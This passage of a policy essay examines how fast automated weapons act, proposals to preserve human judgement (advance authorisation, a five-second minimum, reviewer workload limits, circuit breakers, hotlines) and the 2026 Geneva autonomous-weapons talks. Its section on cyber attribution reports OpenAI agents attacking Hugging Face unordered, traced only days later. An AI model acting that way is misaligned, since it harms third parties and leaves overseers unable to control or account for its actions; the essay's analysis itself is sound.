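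The groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they first responded, which parts of the rival's forces they chose to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis down and used diplomacy alongside military measures. In the last round, though, players who did not understand the rival's AI chose significantly stronger conventional attacks, hoping that a decisive blow would persuade the rival to stop.

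The lack of differences between the groups is weak evidence that AI does no harm, because a study of 29 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so CSIS could not compare a crisis with AI to one without it. People also made all the players' decisions and had time to discuss them, so a flash war could not have occurred however dangerous the technology was. The exercise is better evidence that ignorance about a rival's systems can make people more aggressive, which supports CSIS's call for governments to discuss those systems before a crisis.

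Some players who knew about the rival's AI wanted to attack the systems that helped the rival's leaders decide, to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. But players who did not know about the AI worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software working from outdated information. An attack meant to gain time could therefore make the enemy's automatic responses worse, and neither side could solve this problem by acting faster.

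Another reason for doubt is that a state doesn't have to respond to an attack quickly if it can retaliate later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the possible dangers, but argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that can survive an attack and strike back. A government that expects its missile submarines to survive has less reason to automate its response to a warning. People can also choose not to retaliate against an apparent attack, as Pakistan's leaders did when a stray Indian missile landed there in 2022.

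These arguments are strongest for nuclear weapons, where leaders have kept the formal decision for themselves. CSIS is probably right that no senior leader would hand every decision in a crisis to an algorithm, but a flash war requires only that crews have authorised automatic jamming or fire in some part of the battlefield. The automated exchange might last a minute, and leaders would decide everything after that. Their decisions would be harder than before the exchange, because people would already have died and each side would blame the other.

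### Finding out who attacked in cyberspace

Cyber operations fit the four conditions better than most warfare because they involve almost no physical delay. According to the Sasakawa article, defenders against automated cyber or electronic attacks will unavoidably respond without human approval, since waiting for it would let the attack succeed. That argument justifies blocking an intruder automatically but not retaliating automatically, because the defender must first identify the attacker.

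Identifying the source of an automated attack can take days. AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report and Fortune's coverage in August.

OpenAI identified the probable source of the attack nine days after it began and seven days after it ended. If Hugging Face had been a government with software set to retaliate within a minute, the software would have acted about a week before that finding was available.

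The dates don't show how soon Hugging Face's staff noticed the attack or whom they suspected, and one incident can't establish how long attribution usually takes. An intelligence agency already watching the right networks might identify an attacker faster. But OpenAI could examine its own systems and had no enemy trying to mislead it. The victim of a foreign attack would lack these advantages, and a hostile government could deny responsibility or make the evidence point to someone else.

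Knowing who owned the agents also did not establish what the owner intended. OpenAI had not ordered the attack. A government that traced a similar intrusion to a rival's computers might reasonably take it for a deliberate act of war. The models in Payne's games were similarly shown an opponent's escalation but not the accident that caused it. Software can disconnect an intruder in seconds, before anyone knows who owns it or what the owner intended, and the government can then take nine days to investigate before deciding whether to retaliate.

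## Ways to preserve time for judgement

People cannot undo a missile strike the way they can restore a connection that software cut by mistake. Commanders who want time to consider a strike have to create it by thinking before the operation begins, making the machine wait while it is under way, or halting the fighting long enough to talk to the other side.

### Approving actions in advance

A commander who uses advance authorisation does most of her thinking while she can still consult lawyers and look at recent images. Suppose she is defending a harbour against explosive drone boats. She authorises a gun to fire by itself at boats of a certain shape and speed inside a marked area, for up to two hours and at no more than ten targets. When it reaches either limit, it has to stop until she approves again.

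The time limit matters because her knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the area is clear when she checks it, and a civilian boat strays in once a day on average. The chance that at least one boat has entered after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/24), which is 8 per cent after two hours and 63 per cent after a day. The limit on targets restricts the damage from mistakes. If the gun wrongly classifies one target in 20, the chance of at least one mistake in ten engagements is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Even if a fault makes every classification wrong, the gun stops after ten engagements.

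In return, the commander gives up knowledge of the individual case. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a person operating such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. This matters least when sensors can measure everything that would change the commander's mind. For example, a low object approaching at 300 metres a second in an area closed to aircraft is very probably a missile.

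Hepworth and colleagues want armed forces to rely more on this kind of authority, which they call "meaningful human command". They contrast it with "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, which usually requires that a person can step in and has enough time to understand the information and decide. Hepworth and colleagues object that constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up much of the speed that made the machine useful. In their model, borrowed from mission command, the machine works out how to do the job within the commander's limits, and the commander remains responsible. They therefore accept that nobody may have time to judge when the machine acts.

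An invented story illustrates the proposal. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander orders a robotic vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital, chooses one of three routes, and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the decision when the vehicle is already partway round.

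Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, because a good human subordinate would have done the same. A needless detour usually delays a vehicle by a few minutes, but if an armed vehicle lost contact and followed a target out of its authorised area, the commander's approval might arrive after it had killed someone. Designers could make the weapon stop whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy could disable it by jamming its radio. Someone has to choose between these risks beforehand, and the right choice may be different for an ambulance and an armed vehicle.

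The fallen tree is also an easy surprise to handle, because the vehicle can detect that it has exceeded a limit by comparing 7 with 5. An exceptional case that looks ordinary is much harder to handle. In 2003 the Patriot computer had no basis for flagging the British Tornado as unusual, since a descending jet fitted its criteria for a missile. A rule requiring the computer to refer unusual cases to a person would have made no difference.

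Sensors also can't detect some reasons to hold fire. An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and strategy, describes a hypothetical enemy commander whom an army could lawfully kill, but who is in secret talks about a ceasefire. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the army could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The policy adviser's answer can change overnight. If the attacking commander set a rule on Monday approving a class of targets, she could not have taken account of talks that began on Tuesday.

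S. K. Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients write in case they become too ill to decide about their treatment. The comparison also shows the weakness of the idea, which is that instructions written in advance may not fit the situation that arises. A patient who refuses a ventilator may have been imagining a permanent coma rather than a pneumonia that would pass in a week. Doctors can ask her family what she meant, but nobody can clarify a directive for a weapon that is out of radio contact.

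Approving a rule can therefore replace judging a case only if the commander foresaw the facts that matter and the machine can detect them. Authorisations that expire quickly help in other cases, because she has to look at the situation again before renewing one. The commander in the harbour would do this 12 times a day, which could become routine.

### The five-second minimum

ARI would keep a person in each individual decision and delay the machine to give that person time. Jacqueline Viteznik, the policy analyst who wrote ARI's proposal, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement.

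Viteznik concludes that five seconds allows some judgement with little military disadvantage. That falls between about three seconds, a figure from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars, and about ten seconds, a delay in position reports that made combat identification significantly worse in other studies.

She exempts systems that stop incoming munitions, such as Trophy, Iron Fist and the guns that shoot down artillery shells, from the minimum wait. Commanders could also waive the minimum when they had an operational need. The armed services could require longer waits where a decision is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby, or the type of target is easy to misidentify.

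Viteznik herself raises the obvious military objection that China or Russia may not wait. Against most targets, waiting five seconds would be only a small disadvantage. A truck travelling at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres in that time, and a building does not move. Even if one officer approved 1,000 targets one after another, the waits would add up to only 83 minutes. The disadvantage is much greater in a duel at close range. A tank shell travelling at 1,500 metres a second covers two kilometres in 1.3 seconds, so a crew that waited five seconds might be dead before it fired.

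Waivers could cover the duel, but the minimum would then apply mainly to decisions for which people could have taken much longer than five seconds. Viteznik answers that nothing prevents a commander from setting a longer wait. That is true, but a commander in a hurry may treat the legal minimum as the normal time, and could waive even that for the first day of a war, when reviewers are busiest.

Five seconds would not be enough for the officer in Viteznik's own opening example. She is on a destroyer, and her screen shows a boat marked as hostile with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She can't tell from the screen why the score is not 100 per cent, or whether the radio signal the system detected really came from that boat, and finding out either would probably take minutes. In five seconds she might notice that the boat is in the wrong place, which would be useful, but otherwise she would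 watch a countdown and then approve.

The evidence for both ends of the range is also weak. The three-second minimum comes from drivers, who don't have to judge whether a target is lawful, so an officer may need longer. The ten-second result concerns information that reached people late, so it doesn't limit how long an officer whose screen keeps updating can usefully think. Viteznik also cites the Tornado case, but the Patriot crew had about a minute, far more than her minimum, and still fired.

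The proposal's main advantage is that inspectors could check compliance. A program can refuse to release a weapon for five seconds and record the delay, but a log can't show whether an officer used good judgement. A short delay could also reasonably guard against approvals made by reflex or by pressing the wrong button, though it does little for deliberation.

### Limits on cases per reviewer

The five-second minimum also leaves a gap when many cases arrive together. If a system recommends 20 targets at once, all 20 waits can run at the same time. The officer then has an average of a quarter of a second for each before the weapons may fire. A limit on the number of cases she may approve in a shift would protect her time more directly:

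| Rule for one officer working eight hours | Most cases she could approve | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Five-second wait, cases one at a time | 5,760 | 5 seconds |
| Five-second wait, 20 cases at once | 115,200 | 0.25 seconds |
| Limit of 100 cases | 100 | 4.8 minutes |
| Limit of 30 cases | 30 | 16 minutes |

American law already limits a technician who screens cervical smears for signs of cancer to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. Congress ordered limits in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked technicians were missing cancers. The work resembles military target review in that most cases look routine, a mistake can kill, and a tired reviewer can approve a case without really looking at it.

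A daily limit on approvals per reviewer also makes commanders work out how many reviewers they need. If each reviewer can approve at most 30 targets a day, an army needs 34 reviewers to approve 1,000. A commander with only ten must find more, strike fewer targets or openly break the rule. Without a limit, she could order all 1,000 strikes and leave reviewers less time for each one.

Workload limits suit planned strikes much better than air defence, because a ship under attack can't delay its response to further missiles the way the laboratory can leave its remaining slides until morning. Staff might also get round a limit by counting a compound of 12 buildings as one target. A limit would have changed little for B., the Israeli officer whose procedure required only that he check each target's sex, so limits need to come with a list of what the reviewer must examine.

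The article in War on the Rocks suggests using AI to make each minute of review more useful. One system would propose targets and another would look for legal, ethical and strategic reasons to reject them. Software could also find similar past cases and flag objections that allies might raise. If the second system found an old photograph in seconds, the officer could spend her 16 minutes deciding what it meant.

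According to the article, however, software that sorts the options can determine which ones a commander sees, and questioning its reasoning can take up all the time it saved. The officer might also trust the critic system as blindly as the first, especially if both draw on the same database. The idea is promising for planned strikes, provided the critic has separate information and the commander doesn't use the saved time to approve more targets.

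### Why an army has no exchange to stop it

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a circuit breaker for war. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require them to build the breaker into their autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If the fighting grew too quickly, the breaker would suspend or reduce offensive action on every side. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could find out what had happened.

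A stock exchange can impose a pause on trading because an order becomes a trade only when the exchange's computer matches a buyer with a seller. Opposing armies share no such system, so to pause, each would have to stop its own weapons and trust the other to do so at the same moment.

The exchange also has a single record of prices, while each military keeps its own count of attacks. Suppose two navies agree to pause after 15 missile launches in a minute. One counts 16 launches and stops. The other, which has recognised three of them as decoys, counts 13 and carries on. Jamming would make their counts differ even more. The number of combatants or fronts, which the Center suggests measuring, changes over hours or days, too slowly to trigger a pause within the first minute.

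The Center recognises that a breaker could favour aggressors. An attacker might seize an island in steps too small to trigger the breaker, or seize it quickly and let the breaker hold back the counterattack. The Center proposes designing measures that detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders may sometimes lose ground in the short term, because a wider war would be worse. But if defenders are allowed to keep firing, the attacker will probably fire back, and the exchange the breaker was meant to interrupt will continue.

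The Center's precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check that states destroy their stockpiles. Those inspectors can count shells and return later to see whether they are gone, but a navy could show inspectors software with a working breaker and load a different version the next day. The organisation's investigators have also concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, so even a strong inspection system can fail against a government willing to cheat.

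A military can install a circuit breaker in its own systems without waiting for a treaty. It could let a battery shoot down missiles automatically but require a person to approve any strikes on launchers after the first two. As in the toy model of escalation, restraint by one side can be enough to contain escalation if its responses are mild enough. However, an enemy who learns the threshold can plan around it.

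The designer of such a pause also has to decide how it ends. In 2003, a Patriot battery's launchers were on standby, a kind of manual pause, and the battery fired as soon as they came off it, killing an American pilot. In 2010, the Chicago exchange held an auction to set a new price before it resumed trading. A weapon coming out of a pause similarly needs to discard its old targets and wait for someone to confirm new ones.

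### Hotlines and the AI-incident channel

A pause gives people time to find out what happened, and the quickest way is often to ask the other side. Although a hotline can't stop a weapon, it lets a government explain an accident before its rival decides how to respond. Washington used its hotline to Moscow this way during the *Liberty* incident in 1967.

A hotline helps only if one side calls and the other answers. When India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the two armies had a direct telephone line, but India publicly admitted the accident only two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Chinese officials may have wanted to show displeasure or needed time to agree on what to say.

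On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on AI, as Axios and Reuters reported that month. The channel could help most after an accident that looks deliberate to the other side, as accidents did in Payne's war games. If an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, an officer could tell China within minutes.

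The message has to be true and believable. OpenAI took more than a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If China had asked about a similar intrusion in its first hour, American officials might truthfully have denied any knowledge of it, then looked like liars a week later. A government can also call a deliberate attack an accident. The two countries could build some confidence by using the channel for small incidents, where each can later check what the other said. They also need staff on duty day and night who may speak without first getting a minister's approval.

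Even a good channel would be too slow for an exchange that lasts a minute, but it would help in the hours afterwards, when leaders decide whether to retaliate.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is from the January 2023 version, which ARI still treated as current policy in 2026.

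A captain can satisfy the phrase without approving every shot, by considering what is nearby and what an automatic gun might hit before deciding to switch it on. American diplomats told the other states at the Geneva weapons talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies between weapons and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is sensible, because a rule requiring approval of each shot would prevent Phalanx from doing its job. But it also means that an officer who has 96 seconds per target can't cite the directive to demand ten minutes.

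The directive does include a rule about time, but it applies to the machine. A weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. In effect, the rule requires advance authorisation with limits. Under this rule, a weapon that lost contact could not relax its own limits as the robotic ambulance did.

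ARI acknowledges that the directive has useful safeguards on testing, displays and operator control. But it objects that an operator can comply by approving a recommendation she has only skimmed, and that a weapon can comply without any approval. The directive also covers weapons but not the software that proposes targets for them, so it gives little protection to an officer who approves targets from Maven, even though she may have the most to gain from a rule about time.

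### What the Geneva conference decided

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and finished overnight on 4–5 September 2026. The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the draft.

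GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, deals with time in two places. It calls on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. It also calls on them to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or that it can disable or destroy itself. Neither passage sets a minimum time for the supervisor to review anything, and "timely" could mean before the first shot or hours after it.

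Both passages list things that states "should" do. An earlier draft, from November 2024, would have prohibited the use of weapons without human control and judgement suited to the context, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2025 draft calls such control "needed" but does not include the use of weapons without it in the list of prohibitions. It does ask states to reduce automation bias as far as possible, but proposes no way to measure it.

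The September text is weaker in some respects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text keeps a definition of the weapons, affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethics, predictability, reliability or explainability. Predictability is especially important for advance authorisation, because a commander can responsibly approve a class of actions only if she can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. Neither Human Rights Watch's summary nor the chair's presentation of the text mentions a minimum review time.

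According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that under the text, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people approve only a category of targets and the weapon chooses among them. On this reading, advance authorisation does not exempt a weapon from the rules. Türkiye put on record its understanding that the text does not require constant direct control and allows a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person approved beforehand.

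In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that he removed a paragraph on the manufacture of unlawful weapons after some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria regretted its removal.

Supporters of a treaty wanted the November conference to begin formal negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted negotiations in 2027. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Such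 a ban would remove the cases in which the absence of judgement matters most, without requiring agreement on how long judgement should take.

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the membership, enough to win a vote but far short of consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference, and that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

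The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to an international treaty, and the United States sought flexibility in how people exercise judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both countries argue that existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate accepted that human control is important but said that each state should choose what form it takes. He was not convinced that new limits were needed and thought that these weapons could reduce harm.

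The two governments have a point about detail, because a gunner with two seconds and a planner with two weeks can't follow the same timetable, and diplomats in Geneva are poorly placed to write one for each. But a treaty could limit duration, area and targets without fixing a number of seconds, as the 2025 draft shows. Under national rules alone, a state with strict limits on its weapons can't know whether its rival has any limits. Austria told the same meeting that a patchwork of national approaches could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes.

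The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reported that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, pointing to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the month before in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

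Those states could try to write a treaty outside the convention, where no single opponent could block it. In March, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, had warned of a breakaway treaty in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, and several European countries have recently left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the convention's members will accept by 2028, but it would probably not bind the countries whose automated systems are most likely to meet in a crisis.
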